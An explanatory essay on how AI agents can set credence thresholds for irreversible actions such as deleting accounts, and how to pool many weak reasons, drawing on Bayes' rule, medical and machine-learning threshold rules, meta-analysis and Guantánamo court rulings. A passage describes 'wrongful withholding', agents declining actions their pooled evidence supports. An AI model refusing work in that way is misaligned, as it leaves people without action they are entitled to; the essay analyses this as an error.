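# Credence thresholds for irreversible actions: how AI agents should act on many weak reasons

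## What is a threshold rule, and where does the number come from?

An agent that follows a threshold rule acts only if its credence in some claim reaches a set level, called the action threshold. A credence is the probability, between 0 and 1, that the agent assigns to the claim. Doctors reason this way when they treat a patient whose diagnosis is still uncertain, and courts do so when they ask whether the evidence meets the burden of proof. Engineers now write such rules for AI agents, which are systems built around a language model that can edit files, move money or close accounts. *Rational decision making in medicine* describes the threshold as the link between evidence, which comes in degrees, and an all-or-nothing decision.

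A threshold rule is most clearly appealing when a mistake is permanent, because someone who cannot undo an action should be surer before taking it. Whether the threshold should be 80%, 95% or 99.9% depends on how much a right action would gain and how much a wrong one would lose. Even with a sound number, an agent can misapply the rule, especially when its evidence consists of many small hints and no single proof.

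### Credence, odds and Bayes' rule

Suppose an agent manages the accounts of an online service and can permanently delete them. Before it examines a particular account, it has a 10% credence that the account is fraudulent. Then it notices a warning sign, such as a payment card in someone else's name. How much should this raise its credence?

The arithmetic is easiest in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If 30% of fraudulent accounts show the sign and 10% of honest ones do, the ratio is 3. Bayes' rule then reads:

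new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Here that gives 1/9 × 3 = 1/3. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a credence, which is 25%. Counting accounts gives the same answer. Out of 100 accounts, 10 are fraudulent and 3 of those show the sign, while 90 are honest and 9 of those show it, so 3 of the 12 accounts with the sign are fraudulent. A ratio below 1 would have lowered the credence, and a ratio of exactly 1 would have left it unchanged. Every warning sign in this example has a ratio of 3.

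### From gains and losses to a threshold

Whether 25% is enough depends on the stakes. Let rightly deleting a fraudulent account gain B = 1, wrongly deleting an honest one lose C = 19, and leaving the account alone give 0. The units are arbitrary. At credence *p*, the expected value of deletion is the gain weighted by the chance of fraud, minus the loss weighted by the chance of honesty:

*p* × B − (1 − *p*) × C

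At 25% this comes to 0.25 − 14.25 = −14, a terrible bet. Deletion is at least as good as doing nothing when the expression is zero or more, which means that *p* × B must be at least (1 − *p*) × C. Rearranged, the condition is

*p* ≥ C / (B + C)

With these payoffs the threshold is 19/20, or 0.95. Equivalently, the odds of fraud must be at least C/B, which here is 19 to 1. Deleting one honest user cancels the benefit of deleting nineteen fraudulent ones, so at those odds the agent only breaks even.

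Other stakes give other thresholds.

| Gain from acting rightly (B) | Loss from acting wrongly (C) | Threshold | Odds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.80 | 4 |
| 1 | 19 | 0.95 | 19 |
| 1 | 99 | 0.99 | 99 |
| 5 | 19 | 0.79 | 3.8 |
| 19 | 19 | 0.50 | 1 |

If the account holds a small firm's only copy of ten years of invoices, C is higher, and so is the threshold. If the suspected fraudster is emptying other customers' accounts at this moment, B is higher and the threshold is lower. The threshold depends only on the ratio of C to B, so a gain of 10 and a loss of 190 give 0.95 again. Near the top of the credence scale, a small increase in the threshold requires much higher odds. Moving from 0.95 to 0.99 requires odds about five times as high.

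So a threshold that is right for one decision will be wrong for another, even within a single line of work. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that screens card payments. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, while approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment once its credence in fraud passes about 15%, and a $1,000 payment once it passes about 4%, even though some of the large payments it refuses will very probably be legitimate. An agent that applied the 0.95 threshold for account deletion to card payments would let nearly all the fraud through.

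Every payoff has to be measured from the same baseline, which in the account example is the world in which the agent does nothing. Leaving an account alone therefore has a payoff of zero, even if the account belongs to a fraudster who goes on doing harm. Entering that harm as a cost of inaction and its prevention as a gain from deletion counts it twice, which raises B to 2 and wrongly lowers the threshold to about 0.90. Elkan found a related error in a dataset of German loan applicants that researchers use to test classifiers. Its cost table assigns 5 to lending to a bad customer, 1 to refusing a good one and 0 to either correct decision. But refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same money whoever applied, so both kinds of refusal should have the same value. Suppose one bank has one customer for each of the table's four outcomes, and another has four customers who all borrow and repay.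 The second bank ends up 8 units of money better off than the first, but the table gives a difference of 6.

### The same rule in medicine and machine learning

Several fields arrived at this formula separately, each with its own notation. In medicine it is the treatment threshold of the physicians Pauker and Kassirer, which Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) derive in *The threshold model revisited*. The benefit B is the difference treatment makes to a patient who has the disease, and the harm H is the difference it makes to one who does not. The doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), which is 0.95 when B is 1 and H is 19. The formula gives the threshold that follows from a set of values and does not describe how people decide. Djulbegovic and colleagues add that clinicians have not widely adopted the model because its thresholds have looked implausibly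 far from the ones doctors act on.

In machine learning, this threshold rule is called Chow's rule. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, described the best rule for a recognition system that may decline to classify an input, such as a form-sorting machine that can pass illegible handwriting to a clerk. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, survey later systems that can abstain. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, express Chow's threshold as (cost of rejecting − cost of being correct) / (cost of error − cost of being correct). In the account example, rejecting costs 0, being correct costs −1 (a gain of 1) and an error costs 19, so the threshold is (0 + 1)/(19 + 1), or 1/20. The agent should act only when its chance of being wrong is at most 1/20,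 which means its credence must be at least 0.95.

With two classes and equal error costs, the rule has two cut-offs. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) defines *c* as the cost of abstaining, as a fraction of the cost of an error. The system picks the positive class when its probability is above 1 − *c*, picks the negative class when it is below *c*, and abstains in between. The account agent has only the upper cut-off, because it leaves an account alone whether it thinks the account is honest or is merely unsure. The paper also notes that when *c* is 0.2, a system that knows the probability is above 0.8 doesn't need to know whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. An agent therefore needs to estimate the probability only accurately enough to tell which side of its threshold it falls on.

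*Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (Song, Ward and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to AI agents that answer clinical questions by querying a hospital database. A correct answer to an answerable question scores 1, withholding an answer to one scores 0, and a wrong answer loses λ, so the agent should deliver its answer when its probability of being correct is at least λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 for λ of 1, 4 and 9. When the language model GPT-4o answered freely, 46% of its delivered answers were wrong, and it averaged −3.02 points per question at λ = 9, where a system that refused every question would have averaged +0.03. A separate monitor that enforced the threshold correctly withheld nearly every answer at λ = 4 and λ = 9, because the answers were not reliable enough to deliver.

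DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, consider an agent that can hand a decision to a human instead of acting, at a labour cost smaller than the cost of an error. They prove that the best threshold is 1 − (labour cost / error cost). This is C/(B + C) with escalation as the baseline, where B is the labour cost saved by acting correctly and C is the error cost minus that saving. If an error costs four times as much as the human's time, the agent should act when its credence is at least 0.75.

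### What the formula takes for granted

The derivation covers a single decision between two options, with nothing further to learn. Djulbegovic and colleagues state the last condition explicitly for the medical version. Pauker and Kassirer (1980) showed in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* that once a doctor can order another test, the single threshold splits into two, and testing is the right choice when the probability of disease falls between them. An account agent that could wait a day for another warning sign is in the same position, and the chance to learn more before acting irreversibly can raise its threshold above C/(B + C).

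The payoffs also cover only what happens after the decision. Kaplow (2012), in *On the Optimal Burden of Proof*, objects that courts exist largely to shape what people do beforehand. The prospect of a penalty deters harmful acts, but it also discourages harmless ones that a court might penalize by mistake. In his models the best evidence threshold depends on these effects and can be far from any rule about how probable guilt is in the case at hand. The same objection applies to a service whose honest users would leave if they heard that it deletes accounts on suspicion. An operator could include some of that loss in C, but the loss results from the policy as a whole, and the formula evaluates one deletion at a time.

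The threshold is right only for a well-calibrated agent, meaning that the claims it holds at 90% are true 90% of the time. Suppose an agent deletes whenever it reports 95% but is right only 85% of the time. Each deletion gains 0.85 on average and loses 2.85, so the agent does net damage while following the rule. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that, even with the best threshold, a constant bias in the agent's estimates raises the expected loss, and a larger bias raises it further. Poor estimates can even make a calculated threshold worse than a crude one. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, found this in an assistant that chooses when to offer unrequested help, where a fixed threshold of 0.5 did better than thresholds computed from the losses. This is one reason some people defend fixed thresholds, which ignore the stakes of the particular case.

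### Irreversible actions and wrongful withholding

The loss of 19 is so large because the deletion is permanent. An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects, or if undoing them would be nearly as bad as the whole loss. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on language-model agents, defines irreversibility similarly. It separates actions that leave the world unchanged, actions with an exact inverse, actions that someone can compensate for well enough, and irreversible actions, for which compensation is impossible or too burdensome.

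*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly. A full record of that state must exist, whoever acted must already have the authority to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A backup of a deleted account isn't enough to make the deletion reversible, because it guarantees only the first requirement. The deletion fails the second if whoever deleted the account needs an administrator to restore it, and the third if the owner's customers found the account gone and went elsewhere.

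Such tests are hard to apply to real software. Waghmare and Sufi drew up a draft registry of 536 tools that agents can call and placed 115 of them in the least recoverable class. One of the two then reviewed a sample of 148 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system proposed. The reviewer agreed with the registry on 75 tools and judged 67 others harder to undo than the registry indicated. An agent should therefore not put much trust in a label that marks an action as reversible.

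Permanence makes C larger in a second way. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible action in a task of many steps limits every later correction, so the harm it does includes its later consequences. An accurate figure for C would include both the lost files and the unpaid invoices and missed deadlines that result.

All this favors caution, and much of the work on agents aims to teach them to hold back. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark for that skill, counts abstention as good when an agent withholds a critical action that would be incorrect, harmful or unjustified by what it knows. But agents can also commit wrongful withholding, which is failing to act when the evidence, taken together, and the stakes make acting the better choice. Whether withholding is wrongful depends on the evidence the agent had, not on the outcome. An agent that spares an account at a credence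 of 60% has done nothing wrong under these payoffs, even if the account later proves fraudulent.

To get from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 19 to 1, the evidence must multiply the agent's odds by 171. One warning sign multiplies them by only 3. Each sign is a weak reason, meaning a piece of evidence too slight to take the agent past its threshold on its own. An agent that compares each sign with the threshold separately will therefore never delete anything. But five signs, if they are independent of one another among both fraudulent and honest accounts, multiply the odds by 243, which brings them to 27 to 1, a credence of about 96%. Out of 28 accounts with such a record, 27 are fraudulent on average. Deleting all 28 gains 27 and loses 19, a net gain of 8 compared with leaving them alone.

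The puzzle is that a threshold of 0.95 is correct for these stakes and protects honest users from an irreversible mistake, but it can also stop an agent from doing what its evidence as a whole supports. Lowering the threshold would not solve this. It would have to fall to 0.25 for a single warning sign to be enough to trigger a deletion, and at that credence each deletion loses 14 on average.

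## What goes wrong when weak reasons are judged one at a time?

Evidence about an account rarely arrives all at once. The agent may notice a payment card in someone else's name on Monday and a second warning sign on Thursday, and it has to hold some credence in between. Taking the reasons one after another does no harm if the agent carries each updated credence forward to the next step, because it then ends with exactly the credence it would have reached by considering them together.

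### Why taking reasons in turn is harmless

Let O be the odds of fraud at the start, and let E₁ and E₂ be two warning signs. F stands for a fraudulent account and H for an honest one, so P(E₁ | F) is the probability of the first sign if the account is fraudulent. The odds after both signs are:

one after the other: O × P(E₁ | F)/P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | F and E₁)/P(E₂ | H and E₁)

both at once: O × P(E₁ and E₂ | F)/P(E₁ and E₂ | H)

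The two lines give the same number because the probability that two events both happen is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. The order of the signs doesn't matter either.

The proof holds even if the signs aren't independent, but the agent must work out how many times more common the second sign is among fraudulent accounts that show the first than among honest accounts that show the first. If the signs are independent within each group, this ratio is still 3. Signs that tend to occur together usually add less evidence.

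In this example, 100,000 of a million accounts are fraudulent. Each sign appears in 30% of the fraudulent accounts and 10% of the honest ones, independently of the other signs. The table covers the accounts that show every sign considered so far. Its last column uses the same payoffs as before.

| Signs seen | Fraudulent accounts | Honest accounts | Credence in fraud | Average result of a deletion |
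|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 900,000 | 10% | −17 |
| 1 | 30,000 | 90,000 | 25% | −14 |
| 2 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 50% | −9 |
| 3 | 2,700 | 900 | 75% | −4 |
| 4 | 810 | 90 | 90% | −1 |
| 5 | 243 | 9 | 96.4% | +0.29 |
| 6 | 72.9 | 0.9 | 98.8% | +0.76 |

The agent passes its threshold of 0.95 at the fifth sign, which is exactly as strong as each of the other four. If it had come first, it would have raised the agent's credence only to 25%. Someone who reviewed the deletion afterwards and looked for something especially damning in the fifth sign would find nothing, and might wrongly conclude that the agent had acted on trivial evidence.

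An agent that tests each sign separately against the 0.95 threshold gets a credence of 0.25 each time, so it leaves all 252 accounts with five signs in place and misses a net gain of 72.

### Four ways to lose the total

The simplest mistake is to start again from the prior for each sign. The agent sees a sign, moves from 10% to 25%, which is below the 0.95 threshold, and returns to 10% before the next sign. This can easily happen when an agent handles each alert in a new session with no record of earlier ones. Its credence never rises above 25%, however many such signs it sees, and only a single sign with a likelihood ratio of at least 171 could make it act. Combining the signs within each session is not enough to prevent this. Suppose the agent sees two signs in Monday's session and three in Friday's. It reaches 50% on Monday and 75% on Friday, so it deletes nothing, although the five signs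 together justify a deletion.

An agent with a perfect memory can still fail if it closes the case whenever its credence falls short of the threshold. For example, it might see one sign of fraud, correctly calculate a credence of 25%, and correctly decline to delete the account, but then mark the account as reviewed. When the second sign arrives, there is no open case to add it to. The agent has mistaken a good reason not to delete the account today for a reason to think the account honest, even though it now thinks fraud two and a half times as probable as it did before. The damage is worse if the next reviewer reads "reviewed, no action" as a point in the owner's favor, because a sign of fraud has then lowered that reviewer's credence in fraud.

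The agent also loses the total if it counts how many reasons pass the threshold alone. With five signs of ratio 3, the count is zero out of five, which looks like overwhelming support for leaving the account in place. The agent can also err in the other direction. Suppose it finds one sign with a ratio of 200, which alone would raise its credence from 10% to 95.7%, and two signs of honesty with ratios of 1/3 each. Together the three raise its credence to only 71%, where a deletion loses almost 5 units on average. An agent that acts whenever one reason passes alone will still delete the account. Judging reasons separately therefore doesn't reliably make an agent cautious, because the agent responds only to its strongest reason.

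Rounding also loses the combined effect of many weak signs, but the loss is harder to notice. A sign with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 moves a credence of 10% to 10.9%. Thirty independent signs of that strength multiply the odds by about 17.4 and bring the credence to 66%. But an agent that rounds to the nearest 10% after each sign turns 10.9% back into 10% every time, so it is still at 10% after all thirty. Starting from 10%, this rounding erases the effect of any sign with a ratio below about 1.59. Neither agent should delete the account yet, because 66% is well short of the 95% threshold. After 54 such signs, the agent that doesn't round has passed the threshold, while the agent that rounds is still at 10%. Rounding to the nearest whole percent does much less damage and brings the agent to 61% after thirty signs.

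People round with words as well as with numbers. A reviewer who labels each sign "negligible" and carries forward only that label has rounded a ratio of 1.1 down to 1.

### Counting significant studies

Researchers made the counting mistake for decades when they summarized other people's experiments. In a vote count, a reviewer sorts the studies on a question by whether they found a statistically significant result for the hypothesis, a significant result against it, or no significant result, and takes the largest group as the answer. A result is statistically significant if it would be improbable without a real effect, and the usual cutoff is 5%. A vote count applies this threshold to each study separately.

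*Why vote-counting is bad*, a textbook chapter, gives an invented example of three studies testing whether ibuprofen relieves depression. All three find that it lowers symptoms by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. Only the largest study reaches significance, so "no effect" wins by two votes to one, even though one of the non-significant studies found a larger effect than the significant one. The two smaller studies should have strengthened the case for an effect, but they were counted as evidence against it. In a second version, none of the three results is significant, yet the combined estimate still points to an effect.

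Adding more studies does not fix this. Larry Hedges and Ingram Olkin studied vote counting mathematically in 1980 and showed that more evidence can lead to poorer decisions, as Becker (2007) reports in *Multivariate Meta-Analysis*. This happens when studies have low power, which is the probability that a study gives a significant result when the effect is real. Small studies of modest effects often have a power below one half. In that case, the probability that the vote count misses the effect approaches one as the number of studies grows. Viechtbauer (2016) cites this result from Hedges and Olkin's later book in his lecture slides.

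If every study has a power of 0.3, about 30% of them will be significant, and the share tends to get closer to 30% as studies are added. Luck sometimes produces a majority of significant results when there are only a few studies, but almost never when there are many. A pooled test, which combines the data before applying the 5% standard, becomes more likely to detect the effect as studies are added. The figures below assume independent studies of equal size.

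| Studies, each with power 0.3 | Chance that more than half are significant | Chance that a pooled test is significant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 16% | 89% |
| 10 | 4.7% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 1.7% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 0.1% | over 99.9% |

A reviewer who goes by the majority of twenty studies therefore has a 1.7% chance of finding a real effect, which is far worse than if they had read only one study. This problem disappears when the individual studies are strong. If each of the twenty had a power of 0.8, a majority would be significant 99.7% of the time.

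*Hypothesis setting and order statistic for robust genomic meta-analysis* (Song and Tseng, 2014) compares pooling results with looking for one good result, using a hypothetical gene that has a p-value of 0.1 in each of five studies. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no effect, and the usual standard for significance is 0.05 or lower.) Fisher's method, which adds the logarithms of the p-values, gives a combined p-value of 0.01, and the similar Stouffer's method gives 0.002. A test based only on the smallest p-value gives 0.41, because the smallest of five will quite often be as low as 0.1 by chance. Weak results don't always add up to a strong one, though. For a gene with five p-values of 0.25, Fisher's method gives 0.18 and Stouffer's gives 0.07, and neither is significant.

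Real reviews run into the same problem. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, re-examined a 2019 review by Endsley of whether people perform better when they better understand what is going on around them. They collected 241 correlations from 38 of the papers in her review. Only 117 were significant in the predicted direction, so a simple majority count would have gone against any link by 124 to 117. A meta-analysis of all 241 put the average correlation at 0.29, a medium-sized effect. A study with the typical sample of 24 people has only a 41% chance of finding a significant result for an effect that size. The 0.29 estimate has its own problems, since ten of the papers treated repeated measurements of the same people as independent, but the majority count would have failed for a separate reason, the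 low statistical power of the individual studies.

Endsley had used a different count, with the opposite fault. She gave a paper full marks if at least one of its correlations was significant, and she averaged only the correlations that were significant or nearly so. The papers she reviewed typically reported three correlations each. With a power of 41%, at least one of three independent correlations will be significant about 80% of the time, compared with about 14% of the time if there were no link at all. The average of the selected correlations was 0.46, which Bakdash and colleagues calculate is 56% too high. Both counts ignore how far each result fell above or below the significance threshold, so requiring a majority hides a real effect and requiring only one success inflates it.

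Bushman and Wang (2009), in *Vote-Counting Procedures In Meta-Analysis*, agree that the conventional count is crude, but they defend more sophisticated versions for studies that publish too little to pool in any other way. They have a point, because even a bare count contains more information than a majority rule uses. Suppose 6 of 20 studies are significant in the predicted direction, so the effect clearly loses the vote. If there were no effect, and each study had a 5% chance of such a result, six or more would be significant only about 3 times in 10,000. The six results are therefore strong evidence for the effect, and the reviewer was wrong to compare them with half the studies rather than with the one result expected by chance. Similarly, an account agent that has recorded only "five signs" can recover its full credence of 96.4% if it knows that each sign has a ratio of 3.

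### Control charts and running totals

Factories have had to choose between separate and cumulative tests for about a century. In the 1920s the American engineer Walter Shewhart devised a chart to detect when a machine has gone wrong. In its basic form, an inspector measures a sample at regular intervals, judges each sample alone, and raises the alarm if a measurement falls too far from the target. In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative-sum chart, which keeps a running total.

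Suppose the measurements vary around the target with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and a worn part then raises their average by 1 unit. A Shewhart chart with the usual limit triggers an alarm when one sample is more than 3 units above the target. This happens about once in 740 samples while the machine is working properly. After the part wears, a sample triggers the alarm if it is more than 2 units above the new average. The probability of this is 2.3%, so the inspector waits 44 samples on average for the alarm.

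On the cumulative-sum chart, the inspector takes each sample's distance above the target, subtracts 0.5 and adds the result to a running total, which is reset to zero if it falls below zero. The alarm sounds when the total reaches 5. After the shift, each sample adds 0.5 on average, so the total reaches 5 in about ten samples. False alarms still occur no more often than before, about once in 930 samples. The inspector therefore finds the fault more than four times as fast with the same measurements.

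The running total is Bayes' rule in another form. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, a sample's distance above the target, minus 0.5, equals the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio for a machine that has shifted by 1 unit against one that hasn't. Adding these logarithms is the same as multiplying the ratios, so a total of 5 corresponds to a combined ratio of about 148, not far from the 171 that the account agent needs. The running total's advantage over the Shewhart chart is greatest when single samples are weak evidence. After a shift of 3 units, the Shewhart chart takes only two samples on average to detect it, and the running total is no faster.

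Unlike the mistake of starting again from the prior, the reset to zero discards only evidence that the machine used to be fine and keeps any evidence of trouble that is building up. A machine can break at any time, so a long record of good samples from last month doesn't show that it is sound now. The same reasoning applies to an account that an intruder may have taken over yesterday. But when a question has a fixed answer, such as whether the person who opened the account was using a stolen identity, the agent should keep all the evidence, including the evidence of honesty.

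### Two Guantánamo cases

Judges have argued about evaluating evidence one piece at a time in cases where a person's liberty was at stake. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, gave its fullest account of the error in *Al-Adahi v. Obama* (2010). Pakistani authorities had captured Mohammed Al-Adahi, a Yemeni security guard, in late 2001, and the United States was holding him at Guantánamo Bay. He petitioned for habeas corpus, asking a court to decide whether his detention was lawful. The courts in his case assumed that the government had to show he was more likely than not part of al-Qaida, a threshold just above 0.5.

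The trial judge sorted the evidence into five groups: Al-Adahi's trip to Afghanistan, his meetings with Osama bin Laden, his stay at an al-Qaida guesthouse, his time in a training camp, and his later movements. The judge found each group insufficient. Al-Adahi's ties to bin Laden could not prove membership, the guesthouse stay was "not in itself sufficient", and his attendance at the camp did not meet the government's burden. The judge found no reliable evidence of membership and ordered Al-Adahi's release.

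The D.C. Circuit reversed the order and attributed the mistake to a poor grasp of conditional probability. It used an example from the mathematician John Allen Paulos. A person picked at random from the phone book is unlikely to weigh over 250 pounds, but the probability is considerably higher if the person is known to be over six feet four. The court explained that someone who forgets this may dismiss a fact because it does not prove the case and then evaluate the next fact "as if the first did not exist". An agent that returns to 10% before each new sign makes the same mistake. The threshold of 0.5 also shows that the error doesn't depend on a demanding standard of proof. An account agent with that threshold would still never act on signs that each raise its credence from 10% to only 25%.

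Two smaller pieces of evidence show the error. Al-Adahi wore a model of Casio watch that the military associated with al-Qaida, and the trial judge discounted it because such watches are common. The appeals court answered that the question was about one man with the watch who had also met bin Laden, stayed at the guesthouse and trained at the camp, not about everyone in Afghanistan with a Casio. Those other facts don't need to make the watch stronger evidence, because a likelihood ratio even slightly above 1 raises whatever odds they have produced. Al-Adahi also knew a lot about bin Laden's bodyguards. The judge set this aside because some of them came from his hometown, so he might have learned it innocently. The appeals court objected that a possible explanation isn't necessarily a probable one. An innocent explanation reduces a fact's weight, but the fact has no weight only if it is just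 as likely when the man is innocent.

Georgetown Law's *Al Adahi v. Obama*, a summary of the ruling, records that the appeals court had never before reversed a grant of habeas to a Guantánamo detainee. The case is an imperfect example of weak reasons because the appeals judges thought that attendance at the camp was enough on its own. Their criticism of the trial judge's method still holds, but the outcome did not depend on adding up weak evidence.

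The evidence was more evenly balanced in the D.C. Circuit's *Latif v. Obama* (2011). Adnan Latif, another Yemeni, said he had gone to Pakistan and Afghanistan for medical treatment. The government relied mainly on a report of an interrogation in which he had supposedly admitted that the Taliban trained him and put him on the front line. The trial judge found the report unreliable because it was produced under difficult conditions and contained factual errors, no other evidence confirmed its incriminating parts, and Latif's own account was plausible. Two of the three appeals judges voted to send the case back, partly because they thought the trial judge had taken an "unduly atomized" approach, explaining away each coincidence as if it stood alone.

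Several coincidences in Latif's case needed explaining. The charity worker and the imam in his later account had names closely resembling those of a Taliban recruiter and a Taliban commander, and he had reached Kabul by a route that many recruits had taken. The majority focused on the trial judge's statement that the timing of Latif's departure from Kabul was "not sufficient" to show that he had been fighting. The court had condemned the same wording in Al-Adahi's case.

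Judge David Tatel argued in dissent that the trial judge had not evaluated the evidence separately. He did not defend that practice. The trial judge had focused on the report, surveyed the other evidence and weighed its combined effect on the report's reliability, and the disputed sentence came in the middle of that assessment. "Not sufficient" may mean that a fact does not settle the matter alone, which is true of every weak reason, or that it counts for nothing, which is the error. To tell which is meant, a reader has to see what the judge, or the agent, does with the fact afterwards.

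Tatel also observed that a collection of facts is only as strong as the facts in it. Suppose the government points out that a man accused of drug trafficking drove north from Miami on Interstate 95, a known drug route. Thousands of innocent people drive there every day, so the fact adds almost nothing to the case, whereas the same journey on a lonely country road might count against him. In the terms of the account example, driving on the highway has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The government had not shown whether Latif's route was more like the highway or the country road, and his way out of Afghanistan had passed through Jalalabad, a city of over 160,000 people. An agent does have to judge the strength of each reason separately. It goes wrong only when it compares a single reason with the threshold for the whole decision.

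Tatel argued that the evidence in Latif's favor had to be pooled too. The report's errors, the lack of confirmation and Latif's medical records might each have been too little to discredit the government's case, but the trial judge was entitled to add them together. An agent makes the same mistake with evidence of innocence if it adds up signs of fraud but requires each sign of honesty to prove the owner innocent by itself.

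Another of Tatel's arguments needs a qualification. He reasoned that if a witness to a burglary saw a man of the defendant's build, and the court decides that the man was someone else, the court may ignore the testimony from then on. That is right if the court is practically certain. But if it has decided only that the identification has not been shown to be more likely than not, the testimony still has some weight, and discarding it applies a threshold to one reason alone after all. The trial judge had made this weaker kind of finding, that the government had not proved Latif's benefactor to be a known al-Qaida recruiter. There was also good evidence that they were different men. Latif described his benefactor as skinny, with a big beard and aged between 30 and 40, while other detainees described the recruiter as short, fat and about 27.

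The judges disagreed most sharply about the matching names. The majority found it hard to believe that so many innocent people in Latif's story would happen to resemble the Taliban figures in the report. Tatel compared the report to a game of telephone, in which an innocent account passes from Latif to a translator, a note-taker and a summary writer, and ends up with the same names in sinister roles. The majority replied that a game of telephone needs more than four players. But if Tatel was right about how the report was produced, one garbled conversation created all the resemblances, and the court could not count each of them as a separate reason to believe the report.

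## How should weak reasons be pooled, and when does pooling mislead?

The judges in Adnan Latif's case disagreed about whether the matching names were several reasons or one. An agent has to settle the same question about its warning signs before it combines them, because multiplying likelihood ratios gives the right credence only if the agent counts each separate reason once.

### Adding up the evidence

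As with the running total on a control chart, the agent can add logarithms instead of multiplying ratios, and the sums are then short enough to do by hand:

log of new odds = log of old odds + log of first ratio + log of second ratio + …

The logarithms can use any base. In base 3, each warning sign in the account example adds exactly 1 point, because its ratio is 3. The starting odds of 1 to 9 are −2 points, even odds are 0, and the threshold odds of 19 to 1 are about 2.7. The agent must therefore gain about 4.7 points, which takes five signs, before it may delete. A sign of honesty with a ratio of 1/3 subtracts a point.

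The points add up in this way only if the signs are independent given the truth or falsity of the claim. Among fraudulent accounts, having one sign must not change the chance of having another, and the same must hold among honest accounts. Signs that meet this condition can still occur together more often than chance predicts across all accounts. In the example, 12% of all accounts show any given sign, so two unrelated signs would appear together on 1.44% of accounts. They actually appear together on 1.8%, because fraudulent accounts are more likely to show each sign. An operator who dismissed the second sign as redundant because of this overlap would discard good evidence.

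### Six signs from two sources

Suppose the agent finds six signs of fraud on one account, each with a ratio of 3. If the signs were independent, they would add 6 points and bring its credence to 98.8%, as in the earlier table. But three are alerts from security companies that republish the same list of suspicious internet addresses. The other three are a merchant's complaint, the support ticket that records the complaint, and a risk score that rises automatically when someone opens a ticket. Once the first sign in either group appears, the other two are certain to follow, whether the account is fraudulent or honest, so their ratio given the first is 1. The agent therefore has two independent reasons to suspect the account, worth 2 points, and the right credence is 50%.

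In a million accounts, 9,000 fraudulent and 9,000 honest ones would show all six signs. An agent that made this mistake and deleted them all would expect to gain 0.76 units per deletion but would lose an average of 9. The operator should also have suspected the mistake from the number of such accounts. If the six signs were independent, only about 74 accounts in a million would show all of them, but here 18,000 do.

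To correct for copies, the agent traces each sign to its origin and gives each origin one likelihood ratio. Often it will only suspect that one sign copies another, but even a slight suspicion can sharply lower the second sign's ratio. If there is a 10% chance that the second sign repeats whatever the first one showed, its ratio, given the first, drops from 3 to 1.95. At a 50% chance, it drops to 1.18. The drop is steep because only 10% of honest accounts would show the second sign by coincidence, and a 10% chance of copying nearly doubles that figure among honest accounts that already have the first sign.

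Signs can also share a source of error without being copies. Suppose a detector malfunctions on 5% of honest accounts and raises all its alerts when it does. Any set of its alerts is then at least 5% likely on an honest account and at most 100% likely on a fraudulent one, so the combined likelihood ratio is at most 20. That could raise the account agent's credence in fraud from 10% to at most 69%, so no number of alerts from this detector alone can justify a deletion.

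Dependence between signs can even turn evidence for fraud into evidence against it. Suppose that 10% of honest customers are traveling, and that travel always causes a login from abroad, use of a foreign payment terminal and activity at odd hours. If honest accounts show these signs for no other reason, 10% of them show all three and the rest show none. Fraudulent accounts show each sign 30% of the time, independently, so only 2.7% of them show all three. Seeing all three signs should therefore lower the agent's credence in fraud from 10% to about 3%, although any one sign, considered by itself, would raise it to 25%. In other cases, assuming independence understates the evidence. If night-shift workers log in at odd hours and travelers log in from abroad, but hardly any honest customer does both, the two signs together are stronger evidence of fraud than their separate ratios imply.

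The dependence may also lie in the agent's own estimates. *On the Degree of Confidence for Adverse Decisions* (Schauer and Zeckhauser, 1996) describes a shop employee whose cash drawer is short on five days. The manager believes, from general experience, that a shortage means theft half the time. If she then watches the employee for a day and sees a shortage without any theft, she should lower her estimate for the other days, because they all rest on the same guess about how often a shortage means theft.

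### Reasons, alternatives and conditions

An agent can use the wrong formula even when its findings are independent. The findings may be reasons for a single claim, separate claims of which any one is enough, or conditions that must all hold. Suppose the agent has three findings and would put 25% on each if it looked at that one alone.

| What the three findings are | Calculation | Combined credence |
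|---|---|---|
| Three signs of the same fraud, starting from 10% | odds of 1/9 × 3 × 3 × 3 | 75% |
| Three separate suspected frauds, any one of which is enough | 1 − 0.75³ | 58% |
| Three conditions that must all hold | 0.25³ | 1.6% |

Deleting an account is often correct only if the fraud is real and the agent has the right account. An agent that has seen five signs has a credence of 96.4% in fraud. If it is only 98% sure it matched those signs to the right customer, its credence that the deletion is correct is 94.5%, below its threshold.

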